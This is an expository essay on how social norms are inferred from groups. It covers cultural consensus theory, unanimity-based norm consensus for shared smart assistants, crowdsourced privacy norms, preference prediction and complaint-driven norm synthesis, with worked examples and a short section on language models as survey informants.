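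Romney and colleagues tested the method by giving 41 students in their university's student union 40 true-or-false general-knowledge questions with known answers. The competence they estimated for each student without the answer key correlated at 0.93 with the competence they calculated from it, and the method got 39 of the 40 answers right. Even with only four students, two of whom knew little, it got 37 right.

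With all 41 students, the method's only mistake was to accept that the star of the film *Spartacus* was called Burton, because most of the students believed it. A majority can be wrong about a film because its cast does not depend on what anybody believes. But if nearly everyone in a community holds that hats are impermissible indoors, no reference book can show that they are mistaken about their own norm. In this respect, the theory suits norms better than it suits general knowledge.

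### Testing for a single culture

A vote always produces a winner or a tie, even when the group has no shared view. Cultural consensus theory includes a check for whether a shared view exists. If there is only one set of shared answers, a single factor, competence, should explain nearly all of the agreement between people. A factor's eigenvalue measures how much of that agreement it explains. Romney and colleagues require the first eigenvalue to be several times as large as the second, the rest to be small, and everyone's score on the first factor to be positive. In the student test, the first two eigenvalues were 13.95 and 2.71.

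They applied the check to Weller's data from a Guatemalan town. Her informants classified 27 diseases as contagious or non-contagious, and as needing "hot" or "cold" medicine. For contagion, the first factor explained 69% of the variance and the second 8%. For hot and cold, the figures were 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 informants had negative scores on the first factor. This could have meant that the town had two cultures, so the researchers analysed the 12 informants with positive scores separately, but again found no dominant factor. They concluded that the informants had no coherent shared beliefs about hot and cold medicine, although many writers had assumed that such beliefs were part of Latin American culture. A method for extracting norms needs to be able to show when a community has no shared view.

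However, the check applies to the whole set of questions and can miss disagreement about one of them. In the contagion data, the average competence was 0.82, and the method classified every disease with a confidence above 0.9999, including tonsillitis, which 14 informants called contagious and 10 did not. At a competence of 0.82, each vote multiplies the odds by about 10, so a lead of four votes gives odds of about 10,000 to 1. But if all 24 informants had known the answers that well, ten or more would have been wrong about a given disease only about twice in 100,000 cases. The town much more likely had no settled view on tonsillitis.

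Dempster's rule has the same weakness. Romney and colleagues themselves warn against relying too much on the answer to any one question. Anyone who uses the theory to extract norms should therefore publish the raw split of responses for each norm next to the estimated answer.

### How many people to ask

Because agreement across many questions shows who is knowledgeable, the theory can work with small samples. Batchelder and Romney calculated the minimum number of people needed to classify 95% of yes/no questions with a confidence of at least 0.999. The minimum is 29 people when average competence is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.7, and 5 when it is 0.9.

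The figure of 29 is easy to reconstruct. At a competence of 0.5, each person is right three times out of four, so each vote triples the odds. A lead of six votes gives odds of 729 to 1, slightly below the 999 to 1 needed for the 0.999 standard, and a lead of seven gives 2,187 to 1. A group of 29 people will produce a lead of seven or more on about 95% of the questions. Twenty-nine is a minimum, because the calculation treats the competences as known and assumes that people who guess have no bias. The theory needs little agreement, since a vote of 18 to 11 meets the 0.999 standard even though 38% of the group disagree.

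### When a dissenter looks ignorant

All of this depends on there being a shared answer. If there is one, people who agree with the others probably know it. If there isn't, the theory still gives everyone a competence score, but the score measures only how close their answers are to the most common pattern.

A colleague might know every rule of the office but disagree with a quarter of them. If she answers by her own convictions, she matches the shared answers 75% of the time, and her competence under the theory is 0.5. A newcomer who knows half of the rules and guesses the rest gets the same score. Researchers can avoid confusing disagreement with ignorance by asking "Do people here think it is wrong to play music?" rather than "Is it wrong to play music here?", which invites her own view.

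Better wording doesn't help if a minority has different norms. Suppose the office's team of seven has one set of answers and the team of two has another, and the two sets agree on 60% of the questions. If all nine people have a competence of 0.8 in their own team's answers, members of different teams match only 56% of the time. The one-culture model gives the seven a competence of about 0.8 and the other two about 0.2, so each vote from the smaller team has less than a fifth of the weight of a vote from the larger one. All nine scores are positive and the first eigenvalue is more than three times the second, a ratio researchers often accept as sufficient. The result would look like a single office culture with two members who don't know it very well.

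The opposite error, overrating people's competence, occurs when their answers aren't independent. If two colleagues agree on all their answers beforehand, they match every time, so 2M − 1 equals 1 and the theory's estimate is that both know everything. A shared habit of guessing "no" when a rule is unclear also raises the matching rate. Batchelder and Romney's alternative calculation, which uses covariances, isn't affected by such biases, but the researcher has to know what share of the correct answers are "yes".

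### More than one set of answers

In 2012, Royce Anders and William Batchelder extended the yes/no model to groups with several cultures. *Cultural Consensus Theory for the Ordinal Data Case* (Anders and Batchelder, 2015) does the same for ratings on an ordered scale, and *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses* (Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder, 2014) does so for answers on a continuous scale. In these models, each person belongs to one culture and answers according to its key. The correlation between two people's answers is the product of three numbers: how closely the first person follows their culture's key, how closely the second follows theirs, and how closely the two keys agree. If there is only one culture, the last number is 1 and the model reduces to the original one.

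When respondents belong to several cultures, there are several large eigenvalues, and their number suggests how many answer keys to look for. The researcher chooses a number of keys, fits the model, simulates new data from it and checks whether the simulated eigenvalues resemble the real ones. The model also assigns each person to a culture, so the researcher doesn't need to know beforehand who belongs to which. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023) describes this situation as having multiple "ground truths", because the consensus itself makes an answer true.

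This is the right correction for the office with two teams, but it would probably fail there in practice because two people form only one pair, and one pair's unusually high agreement could easily be a coincidence. The model also assigns each person to exactly one culture, though someone may follow one group's rules on noise and another's on money. Finding two answer keys shows how the group is divided, but it doesn't determine which rule the group should adopt.

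### Language models as informants

Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) applied the theory to language models in *Carefully Considering Culture*. They compared people's answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values, with answers from ten models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The data covered 12 topics in ten countries, five of them ethnically diverse and five less so. They asked each model to answer for a given country, using six prompts.

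Pothugunta and Lalor first added the models to the human respondents and estimated everyone's competence together. The models scored higher than people on some topics, while people scored highest on others, including social values, norms and stereotypes. Pothugunta and Lalor caution that a higher score means closer agreement with the majority pattern, not better cultural knowledge.

They then estimated the shared answers separately for people and for models. "Extra agreement" in the table is the share of variance the first factor explains among models minus the share it explains among people.

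| Topic | Same answer, diverse countries | Extra agreement | Same answer, less diverse countries | Extra agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 80% | +0.23 | 88% | +0.12 |
| Ethical values and norms | 34% | −0.10 | 50% | −0.22 |
| Happiness and well-being | 44% | −0.03 | 36% | −0.31 |
| Science and technology | 36% | +0.20 | 48% | +0.15 |

On corruption, the models mostly reached the same answers as people but agreed with each other more than people do. On ethical values and norms, the topic closest to this subject, they reached the human answer on at most half of the questions. The results for science and technology bear most directly on the theory's central assumption, because there the models agreed with each other more than people did, but on answers that differed from the human ones more than half the time. A researcher who had interviewed only the models could have mistaken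 their agreement for knowledge of the country's culture.

The size of the extra agreement is uncertain because the models' answers were not independent. The 60 sets of answers for each country came from only ten models, five of them from the Qwen family, so some of the agreement is probably between answers from the same model or from closely related ones. All ten models are also older than the leading models of 2026.

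### Paying people to predict the common answer

In a method the economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber published in 2013, participants read a description of a situation and rate how socially appropriate each possible action is. They earn a bonus if their rating matches the one that other participants most often give. Their own opinion doesn't affect the bonus, so they do best by predicting what the others will say, and a norm that everybody knows is the obvious guide.

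Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, used this method to test whether people apply different norms to a language model acting for someone. In their first experiment, 1,153 people from a representative British sample considered a Dictator Game, in which one person decides how to split £10 with another who has no say. They rated all 11 possible splits on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate", coded as −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1. Half of the participants rated splits chosen by the person, and the other half rated splits chosen by a language model to which the person had delegated the decision. Participants received 75p, plus 50p if their rating of a randomly chosen split was the most common one in their half.

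The second experiment used the Ultimatum Game, in which the other player can reject the offer and leave both with nothing. The two experiments had 2,658 participants in total, from Britain and the United States. Participants judged splits by a language model in the Dictator Game less appropriate than the same splits by a person, although the most common rating did not change. They considered it more appropriate to reject an offer from a model than one from a person, but they did not consider it less appropriate for a model to do the rejecting. A program that stored only the most common rating would have missed the first difference, so the average rating is worth keeping too.

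As evidence that such ratings capture real norms, Niszczota and Antoniou cite Krupka and Weber's original finding that the ratings predict what people choose. When the norm differs between two situations, so does behaviour, while people's willingness to comply stays the same. Predicting behaviour is a stronger test than agreement among the raters, who might converge on an answer just because it is easy to guess. They might settle on an equal split, for instance, because it is an obvious choice, even if nobody feels bound by it.

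The payment makes the method well suited to Bicchieri's definition of a social norm, which depends on what members expect of each other. It also prevents the method from detecting pluralistic ignorance. In the firm where everyone stays until seven, employees would earn the bonus by rating an earlier departure inappropriate, and each payment would confirm their mistaken belief about their colleagues. Members of a minority likewise have a financial reason to report the majority's norm instead of their own. Researchers who suspect separate norms would have to identify the subgroups beforehand and pay people for matching others in their own subgroup.

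A survey can avoid choosing between private views and expectations by asking about both. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) asks humans and models whether they agree with a commonsense statement and whether they think most people would. The consensus score is how often a respondent's own view matches the majority's, and the awareness score is how often they predict the majority's view correctly. The study then combines the two scores into a geometric mean, which again fails to distinguish competent dissenters, who can predict the majority's view but often don't share it. Someone who shares the majority's view on half of the statements but predicts it on 98% gets 0.70, the same as someone who scores 0.70 on both.

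## Finding rules that every member accepts

Cultural consensus theory estimates an answer that most of a group shares, so a member who disagrees is overruled. *Multi-user Norm Consensus* (Serramia, Criado and Luck, 2024) is stricter and counts a rule as a consensus norm only if every member accepts it.

Requiring every member to accept a rule gives everyone a veto, which would block the nine colleagues' two rules about music. The method gets around vetoes by narrowing the context in which a rule applies. If some colleagues accept music after six o'clock and the rest accept it at low volume, the method infers that all of them accept quiet music after six, even if nobody proposed that rule.

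Serramia and colleagues consider machines that several people share. Their examples include a smart assistant in a meeting room and a care robot in the common room of a nursing home, where some residents like music and others want silence. Devices such as Alexa let only one user set preferences and can't tell users apart. The researchers imagine that people's phones will send their preferences to the machine as a group gathers, and that the machine will work out on the spot what everyone present accepts.

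### Four kinds of consensus and three demands

Each member can mark an action in a context as appropriate or inappropriate. If a member leaves it unmarked, the program treats that member's view as unknown. Some contexts generalise others, as "files" generalises "voice recordings" because every voice recording is a file. Contexts can also combine, so "files, with notification" is narrower than "files". Someone has to give the program this hierarchy. Olson and colleagues list a similar need for background knowledge among the limitations of their work on changing instructions.

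For any action in any context, there are four possibilities:

- Consensus is absent if someone approves of the action in this context or a broader one, while someone disapproves of it in this context or a narrower one.
- Consensus is positive if there is no such clash and every member approves of the action in this context or a broader one.
- Consensus is negative if there is no such clash and every member disapproves of the action in this context or a broader one.
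- Consensus is unknown in all other cases, usually because some members haven't given a view.

The program then looks for a set of norms that meets three requirements. The norms must be aligned with the members' preferences, so every permission needs a positive consensus and every prohibition needs a negative one. They must be maximally regulatory, meaning that wherever a consensus exists, some norm covers it. Without this requirement, a program could meet the first one by issuing no norms at all. Finally, the set must be minimal, meaning that no smaller set would regulate the same situations. This favours broad rules, since one rule about files can replace separate rules about photos, letters and spreadsheets.

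The norms only permit or prohibit actions. A member who calls an action appropriate hasn't said whether anyone ought to do it, so the method can't distinguish optional actions from obligatory ones.

### The meeting-room assistant

In the paper's example, Anna, Ben and Claire are about to meet in a room with a smart assistant. Anna approves of sharing files but disapproves of sharing voice recordings. Ben approves of sharing files. Claire approves of sharing if the assistant notifies them. They have given no other preferences.

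The program starts with propagation, which extends each approval or disapproval to narrower contexts. Ben's approval of sharing files therefore also covers voice recordings. Anna's doesn't, because a preference a member has stated takes priority over one the program infers. The program also creates a context for the remaining files, "files other than voice recordings", and records that Anna and Ben both approve of sharing those.

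Anna's preferences are now contradictory, since approving of sharing files in general implies approving of sharing voice recordings. People often talk like this. Someone might be happy for the whole family to see a photo and then make an exception for their father, who is part of the family. The next step, cancellation, removes Anna's approval from the broad context and keeps it in the narrower one. This leaves the following picture:

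| Context | Approve | Disapprove | Cost in the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Ben | nobody | 1 |
| Voice recordings | Ben | Anna | ruled out |
| Files other than voice recordings | Anna, Ben | nobody | 2 |
| With notification | Claire | nobody | 1 |

The program now has to solve a set-cover problem. A context covers the members who approve of it, and the program needs a combination of contexts that covers everyone. The resulting rule applies only where all the chosen contexts hold. Each context has a weight of 1, plus 1 for every broader context among the candidates, so the combination with the lowest total weight contains few, broad contexts.

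Let x be 1 for a context that the program chooses and 0 for one that it doesn't. The program minimises

x(files) + 2·x(files other than voice recordings) + x(notification)

under these constraints:

- To cover Anna, it must choose "files other than voice recordings".
- To cover Ben, it must choose "files" or "files other than voice recordings".
- To cover Claire, it must choose "with notification".
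- It can't choose both "files" and "files other than voice recordings", because one includes the other.

(The sum in the paper also has a term for voice recordings, but it has no effect because choosing them would not help to cover anyone.)

The only solution is "files other than voice recordings" together with "with notification", at a cost of 3, so the norm is that the assistant may share files other than voice recordings if it notifies people. The program then excludes this combination and any narrower version of it, and searches again until it finds nothing new, which here happens after one norm. A parallel search for prohibitions finds none, because only Anna disapproves of anything.

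As a result, no norm covers voice recordings. Anna refused to have them shared, but the program prohibits sharing only when everyone disapproves of it. An assistant that does anything its norms don't prohibit would share them, so the method protects Anna only if the assistant refuses by default, as Karli's did, or asks first.

The definition of positive consensus also has a gap where contexts partly overlap. Suppose Anna still refuses to have voice recordings shared, but her approval now covers only sharing with notification. Sharing a voice recording with notification then falls under both her refusal and her approval. Serramia and colleagues intend to leave such clashes unspecified. But under their definition, only objections in the same context or a narrower one count, and Anna's objection to sharing voice recordings in general is broader, so she is counted as approving. The program would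 then permit sharing all files with notification, including the recordings she refused to have shared. Olson and colleagues' rule that the prohibition applies in partial overlaps would prevent this.

### How fast the search is

Set cover is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Serramia and colleagues therefore timed their program on 4,200 synthetic graphs, each with 100 contexts and five users. They varied how many contexts generalised others and how many of the users' preferences the program was given. The program found 179,296 consensuses on an ordinary 2018 laptop, taking 0.038 seconds each on average and 0.88 seconds at most.

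These times are for a single consensus, and a group can have many. The average graph had about 43, which would take 1.6 seconds. The graph that took longest had 7,612, which at the average speed would take nearly five minutes, long enough to delay a meeting. Serramia and colleagues consider so many consensuses unrealistic. Solving times were longest when hardly any contexts generalised others and the program had about 20% of the preferences. Some combinations of contexts may be impossible, such as daytime and night-time at once, and a program given this information could skip them.

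A minimal set is the smallest set of norms that regulates everything the members agree on. Minimality was meant to help people understand the norms, but a minimal set can still be large, and even 43 norms about a single action would be a lot to understand.

The test measures only speed. The preferences were artificial and no person saw the resulting norms, so the results don't show whether a real group would endorse them. Other methods have similar gaps. Alcaraz, Mualla and colleagues reviewed 35 studies of norm identification in multi-agent systems in *Norm mining, identification, and detection* (2026) and found shortcomings in scalability, adaptability and real-world applicability.

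### A threshold for larger groups

Unanimity becomes less likely as a group grows. If each member independently has a 95% chance of approving of an action, a group of five will be unanimous 77% of the time, but a group of 50 only 8% of the time. For larger groups, Serramia and colleagues suggest a different coverage constraint, under which the program would accept a combination of contexts if the number of members covered is above a threshold. They give a formula for this but don't work through an example.

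In the meeting room example, if two of the three colleagues are enough, two combinations pass, and each permits something the third colleague has not approved. "Files other than voice recordings" covers Anna and Ben, so the assistant may share those files without notifying anyone, although Claire has approved of sharing only with notification. "Files" and "with notification" together cover Ben and Claire, so the assistant may also share any file, including the voice recordings that Anna refused, if it notifies people.

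Overriding Anna's refusal is more serious than ignoring a preference that Claire never stated, but the formula treats the two alike. Cancellation left Anna with no recorded view on "files", so the program treats her as if she hadn't answered. This did no harm in the example because unanimity still required the program to find a context that covered her. A safer version would require fewer approvals but exclude every case that any member has refused, so members could still veto a rule, but only by objecting.

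Another way to relax unanimity is to measure how much people would have to concede. *Cyber-human social co-operating system* (2025) describes a "consensus-building facilitator" that takes participants' preferences about policy options and looks for the proposal that requires the fewest "widening operations", which are steps by which participants extend what they would accept. The program counts these steps across all participants, so an option that needs two steps from one person beats one that needs a single step from each of three people, even though one person then makes all the concessions.

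The facilitator also computes a compromise that aligns the participants' preferences with as few changes as possible, spread as evenly as possible. If the participants still don't agree, it changes the options and asks them again. People can therefore reject what the program has worked out for them, which they can't do in the meeting room.

### When silence counts as approval

Ben never mentioned voice recordings, but the program recorded him as approving of sharing them because he approved of sharing files. Anna's answers show why this is risky. She also approved of sharing files, but her separate answer about voice recordings showed that she didn't mean to include them. Without that answer, the program would have recorded her as approving of sharing them too.

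In the example, the inference about Ben has no effect on the norm because Anna's objection excludes voice recordings. But if Ben and Claire met without her, the program would permit the assistant to share any file as long as it gave notice. That rule would cover voice recordings, which neither of them has mentioned.

There is a reasonable case for the inference, because people tend to approve of something in general and then list exceptions, so someone who lists none may well have none. Nobody could approve every type of file separately, and without generalising, the program would find very little consensus. The inference works if Ben considered possible exceptions and found none. If he read "files" and thought of spreadsheets, he hasn't made up his mind about voice recordings, but the program counts him as approving of them.

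A member who states no preferences doesn't count as approving. If a fourth colleague joined the meeting without stating any preferences, no context would cover her and the program could not produce any norms. This requirement is much stricter than the 2024 theory of testimony, in which one trusted speaker can be enough.

Requiring every member's acceptance also makes the result depend heavily on who counts as a member. Frik, Zhan and colleagues, in *Who Cares?*, surveyed 761 people in the United States about data from smart-home devices. They point out that bystanders' preferences vary and may differ from those of the primary users. A visitor whose phone sends no preferences would block every norm if the program counted her, but if it left her out, "everyone" would mean the device's owners.

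### Asking a crowd about every case

A survey can reduce the need for inference by asking about specific cases. Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues (2016) did this for privacy at universities in *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms*, starting from contextual integrity, a theory by the philosopher and co-author Helen Nissenbaum. In this theory, privacy means that information flows in a way that suits its context. A complete norm specifies the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the conditions of the transfer.

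The researchers generated a yes/no question for each combination, such as whether a professor may share a student's grades with a teaching assistant if the assistant requests them. This gave about 28,000 possible questions, which experts cut to 1,411. The 451 respondents were American students or recent graduates aged 18 to 26. Each answered 88 or 89 questions and could also reply that a question made no sense. About 30 people answered each question.

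With a threshold of more than 50% "yes" answers, the community approved 315 of the 1,411 norms (22%). With a threshold of 66%, it approved 115 (8%). The published version, *Learning Privacy Expectations by Crowdsourcing Contextual Informational Norms* (2016), describes the agreement as a "strong majoritarian consensus". Majority approval is a much weaker requirement than unanimity, since a norm can pass at the lower threshold without the approval of 14 of 30 respondents.

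To choose a threshold, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues counted how often each respondent's answers differed from the community's norms. The total was lowest for thresholds between 40% and 60%, and they took this as a guide for where to set the threshold. Almost any survey would give this result, because a threshold of one half follows the larger side on each question and so always minimises the total. The finding therefore provides little evidence about whether a bare majority is enough to establish a norm.

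The same data provide a test of whether general approval extends to specific cases. Shvartzshnaider and colleagues translated the approved norms into logical rules and used a theorem prover to check whether those rules allowed anything that the community had not approved. They found no such cases when they treated every role as separate. But a department chair is always a professor, and a teaching assistant may also be a student. Once they added such facts, the approved rules did not rule out 138 of the 1,096 unapproved flows of information, or 13%. For example, respondents approved of a professor sharing a student's test result with a teaching assistant, but not with other students.

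The respondents presumably thought of teaching assistants as staff and did not consider that some are also students. Ben may have overlooked something similar when he approved of sharing "files". The 13% figure compares majority answers, and different people answered different questions, so it is not an error rate for individuals. Only 645 of the 1,096 unapproved flows had a majority of "no" answers. The others included ties and questions that many respondents found meaningless.

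The theorem prover also looked for chains of permitted transfers that lead to a transfer the community had not approved, and found 59 violations at the 66% threshold. In one of them, a teaching assistant may tell a professor about the attendance of a student who is performing poorly, and a professor may tell the department chair. Only 17% of respondents approved of the assistant telling the chair directly. Shvartzshnaider and colleagues read this as a sign that the rules may violate people's expectations. But the answers may be consistent if respondents want the professor to decide what reaches the chair.

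Surveys of this kind are cheap. For *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity*, Apthorpe, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues asked 1,731 American adults about 3,840 flows of information from smart-home devices. The survey cost $2,800 and took less than six hours.

In *Privacy Norms for Smart Home Personal Assistants*, Abdi, Zhan and colleagues (2021) asked 1,737 people about voice assistants in the home. The 825 questions covered 15 types of data in eight scenarios, and each person answered about 170 of them on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (completely acceptable). The researchers derived 17 norms from these preferences. Such a small set of rules is easy to explain to users, but the averages hide minority views. For example, sharing video call data with the assistant's provider had an average rating of 2.44 even if users could delete the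 data, but some respondents were in favour of it.

### Predicting what people haven't said

Setting rules for a household or a meeting requires knowing the preferences of the particular people in it, and asking them about 825 cases is impractical. Even a few questions can produce misleading answers. *Predicting Privacy Preferences for Smart Devices as Norms* (Serramia, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) points out that people accept cookie banners without reading them and often leave default privacy settings unchanged. Someone who wants to start using a new app may agree to whatever it asks.

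Serramia, Seymour and colleagues instead predict a person's missing answers from the answers of similar people, as online shops do when they recommend products. In a simple case, two users refuse to share data with their assistant's manufacturer. One also refuses to share data with outside developers, so the program predicts that the other would too.

The researchers tested this on Abdi and colleagues' survey data. They set aside 347 participants and tried to predict about 35 of each person's answers from about 71 of their other answers. The program calculated the distance between two people by adding up the differences between their answers to the questions both had answered. It then predicted each answer by averaging the answers of everyone at distance zero, or of the five closest people if fewer than five matched exactly. The table shows the average difference between the predicted and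 actual answers on the five-point scale. The second column covers the 100 participants whose answers varied most.

| Basis for the prediction | All test participants | 100 most varied |
|---|---|---|
| Similar people | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Survey average | 1.04 | 1.29 |
| Random guess | 1.61 | 1.88 |

Similar people were clearly a better guide than the average, and the program often predicted correctly that someone would approve of a flow that most people reject. Predictions were more reliable when the similar people agreed with each other. Surprisingly, how similar they were to the person had almost no bearing on reliability, possibly because the program added up the differences in answers without dividing by the number of shared questions. Someone who shared only five questions with the person could appear closer than someone who shared 50 and gave nearly the same answers.

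The program turns predictions into norms by first converting them to a scale from −1 to 1. In the simplest version, it prohibits an action at −0.25 or below and permits it at 0.25 or above. Between those values it produces no norm, and the device can ask for consent instead. Another version requires stronger predictions when confidence is low. At full confidence, it permits an action at 0.33 or above but prohibits one only at −0.67 or below, so 0.5 is enough to permit an action but −0.5 is not enough to prohibit one. This is backwards for privacy, because sharing too much usually does more harm than sharing too little. The researchers offer the formula only as an example, and suggest making prohibitions easier to trigger in sensitive contexts.

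In the same study, 47 participants each answered 32 questions and then rated the appropriateness of three predicted norms and three random ones. They had not stated a preference on any of the six. The predicted norms scored higher by a statistically significant margin, closing 24% of the gap between the random norms' average rating and a perfect score of 5. That gain is modest, especially since the program skipped cases in which its prediction was too weak to produce a norm. The study still provides evidence of what people think of the norms, which the timing test for *Multi-user Norm Consensus* does not.

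The 2023 method assumes one user per device, and the 2024 method finds agreement among several users but can use only the preferences it is given. The two could be combined so that the program predicts what Ben thinks about voice recordings instead of inferring it from his view of files. But errors accumulate when a rule needs everyone's approval. If each prediction has an 80% chance of being right and the errors are independent, all five predictions for a group of five are right only 33% of the time. A predicted approval is therefore better used as a suggestion that Ben can confirm or correct than as his vote.

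## Norms proposed, debated and voted on by members

In the methods described so far, someone other than the members decides which questions to ask. Members can also start the process themselves, by complaining about what others do or by proposing a rule. Some methods turn complaints directly into norms, while others add a discussion and a vote before a norm takes effect.

### From a collision to a norm

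The methods based on complaints grew out of work on traffic. In *On-line norm synthesis for open Multi-Agent Systems*, Morales (2015) describes a "norm synthesis machine", a program that watches agents from outside and writes rules for them. He designed it for open systems, where agents come and go and nobody can inspect how they work. He argues that letting agents negotiate their own norms doesn't suit such systems, because some may be unable or unwilling to negotiate.

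In his running example, two cars reach a junction at the same moment, drive on and collide. The machine examines the moment before the collision, picks one of the cars, and prohibits what that car did in the situation as its driver saw it. If it picks the car that had the other on its right, the new norm prohibits driving on when a car is approaching from the right.

The machine then monitors two ratios. Effectiveness is the share of cases of obeying the norm that are not followed by a conflict, and necessity is the share of cases of breaking it that are. If drivers obey a norm 50 times and collide in two of those cases, its effectiveness is 0.96. If they break it ten times and collide in four, its necessity is 0.4. The machine drops a norm when either ratio stays too low. A norm that everybody obeys produces no evidence of its necessity, so the method relies on some agents breaking the rules.

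The machine also merges norms to keep the rulebook short. For example, three norms about stopping for a police car, an ambulance and a fire engine can become one norm about emergency vehicles. IRON, the mechanism from Morales's earlier work with colleagues, merges them only once it has created all three and all three work well. A later version, SIMON, needs only two of the three. This makes the rulebook shorter still, but the general norm may cover a case the machine has never observed. If one of the merged norms later performs badly, the machine withdraws the general norm and restores the others.

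### Complaints as evidence of what users want

*Automated synthesis of norms in social networks* (Mendizabal Borda, 2015) adapted these methods to online communities. The motivating case was Fanscup, a football fan website whose managers had made its most active users moderators. Some moderators never moderated anything, and others enforced their own opinions instead of the site's rules, which most users had never read.

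Under the new method, a complaint about an upload counts as a conflict, as a collision does in traffic. The program then drafts a norm that prohibits the uploader from posting that type of content in that section of the site. It can still measure the norm's necessity from how often prohibited uploads lead to complaints, but not its effectiveness, because a user who posts no spam may be obeying the norm or may never have wanted to post any.

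IRON and SIMON activate a norm after a single conflict. This makes sense for collisions, but one complaint is weak evidence of what a community wants. Mendizabal Borda therefore presents a third method, DESMON, which keeps each new norm inactive while it collects evidence. Once it has more than a minimum number of observations, it activates the norm only if its average necessity is above a threshold by a set margin, and discards it only if the average is below the threshold by the same margin. The margin prevents small fluctuations from switching the norm on and off. In the experiments, the minimum was 50 observations and the margin was 0.05.

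Suppose two out of three listeners complain whenever someone plays music aloud in the office, so a ban has a necessity of 0.67. With a threshold of 0.6, DESMON activates the ban because 0.67 is above 0.65. With a threshold of 0.75, it discards the ban because 0.67 is below 0.70. With a threshold of 0.7, it does neither and keeps collecting evidence.

The "DE" in DESMON stands for "deliberative", which here means only that the program waits for more evidence. Users contribute only complaints. They don't argue or vote, and they don't see a norm until it is active.

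### The test with simulated users

Mendizabal Borda compared the three methods in a simulated community of 100 users. These users represented the most active 1% of a community of 10,000, so the other 9,900 had no influence on the norms. "Moderates" posted acceptable content and complained about all the spam they saw. "Spammers" posted only spam and never complained about it. At each time step, every user viewed one item and had a 5% chance of posting one. Users broke the norms that applied to them 30% of the time.

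The share of moderates was 30%, 50% or 70%, and the threshold was 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. Each of the 15 combinations ran ten times, for 5,000 steps per run. A run counted as settled if the set of active norms stayed the same for 1,000 steps.

| Share of moderates | IRON | SIMON | DESMON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | one norm per spammer | one norm | one norm |
| Equal to the threshold | does not settle | does not settle | does not settle |
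| Below the threshold | does not settle | does not settle | no norms |

DESMON settled in 12 of the 15 combinations, and the other two methods settled in six. When too few users objected to spam, IRON and SIMON kept discarding the ban and then reviving it at the next complaint, whereas DESMON never activated it. IRON also produced up to 70 norms that each banned one spammer. To merge these into a general ban, it needed a norm for every user, but moderates never did anything that would produce one. SIMON and DESMON both produced a single rule banning all users from posting spam in any section.

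Simulated users are useful for finding faults of this kind because researchers know their opinions exactly and can check whether a program responds to them as intended. Nobody is harmed if the rules change every few minutes. The test shows that a method that reacts to single complaints is unsuitable for a divided community.

The experiment provides almost no evidence that DESMON would discover what a real community wants. Because the moderates complained about all the spam they saw and the spammers about none, the necessity of a ban roughly equalled the share of moderates, and the result depended on whether that share exceeded the threshold. Real users often ignore a post they dislike. If 70% of users wanted spam banned but each reported only one in five of the spam posts they saw, necessity would be about 0.14. With a threshold of 0.3, DESMON would discard the ban, because it counts everyone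 who doesn't complain as content. A small group that reports everything it dislikes could have the opposite effect.

Mendizabal Borda concludes that DESMON captures the majority's opinion, but this depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.1, the method banned spam in a community where 70% of the users were spammers. Banning spam is welcome, but the same threshold could let 30% of a community ban a minority's language or religion. The simulated users couldn't persuade each other or change their minds, and faced no penalty for breaking a norm. Mendizabal Borda left tests with real people to future work.

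### Requests, drafts and an "Oracle"

A program can learn from complaints what people dislike, but not what rule they would prefer. *A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS* (Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget, 2020) describes a system in which members can ask for a specific rule. A request must state the context and the reason, and it includes a proposed norm if the member can write one. A member might send a request because obeying the current norms causes conflicts, because breaking them is repeatedly the sensible choice, or because a new norm would make everyone better off.

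The request goes to a "synthesizer", an agent responsible for some of the members. It either filters out the request or drafts a norm and posts it on a discussion board, where it may have to defend the draft against objections from other synthesizers. They can revise the draft, but it must still meet the need behind the request. They decide on the draft by consensus, by a vote or by some agreed percentage. If they approve the norm, it goes to an "Oracle", a final decision-maker with a view of the whole system. The Oracle can include a human. If they reject the norm, the synthesizer tells the member and can give reasons, so that the member can try again.

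The design has a precedent in a 2013 system by Campos and colleagues, in which "assistant" agents decide on new regulations by majority vote. Those assistants act when they notice a problem themselves, whereas Morris-Martin and colleagues want the members to start the process, citing the political economist Elinor Ostrom's principle that people affected by rules should take part in making them. Mendizabal Borda also cites Ostrom, for the point that people who help to change the rules are more likely to follow them. This presumably requires people to know that they took part, which is doubtful when their complaints are averaged together.

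Members have less power in this framework than Ostrom's principle suggests. They can make requests, but only synthesizers can read the discussion board or vote. Morris-Martin and colleagues decided against letting members read the board because every member would then need to be able to follow the arguments. This concern is reasonable for simple software agents but much weaker for people. Once a norm is in force, members can still refuse to adopt it, and widespread violation may lead to its removal.

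Voting through synthesizers can also hide opposition. Suppose three synthesizers each represent three of the nine colleagues in the office, and each votes as most of its three wish. Six of the nine support Rule A, the ban on playing music aloud. The vote for Rule A is unanimous if the three who don't support it each have a different synthesizer, but two to one if they all have the same one. The framework is a proposal that hasn't been tested in an experiment, so nobody has yet shown how often this would matter.

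### A debate over Rule A

Morris-Martin and colleagues do not specify how the synthesizers should argue or how to weigh the arguments. One simple procedure is to let people rate each argument and then compare the two sides. Suppose a colleague on the team of seven requests Rule A because she can't follow her phone calls when others play music. The office collects three arguments, and all nine colleagues rate each one from 1 (very weak) to 5 (very strong).

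| Argument | Team of seven | Team of two | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| For: calls are hard to follow over music | 4.29 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| Against: music helps some people concentrate | 2.86 | 5.00 | 3.33 |
| Against: a silent office is gloomy | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

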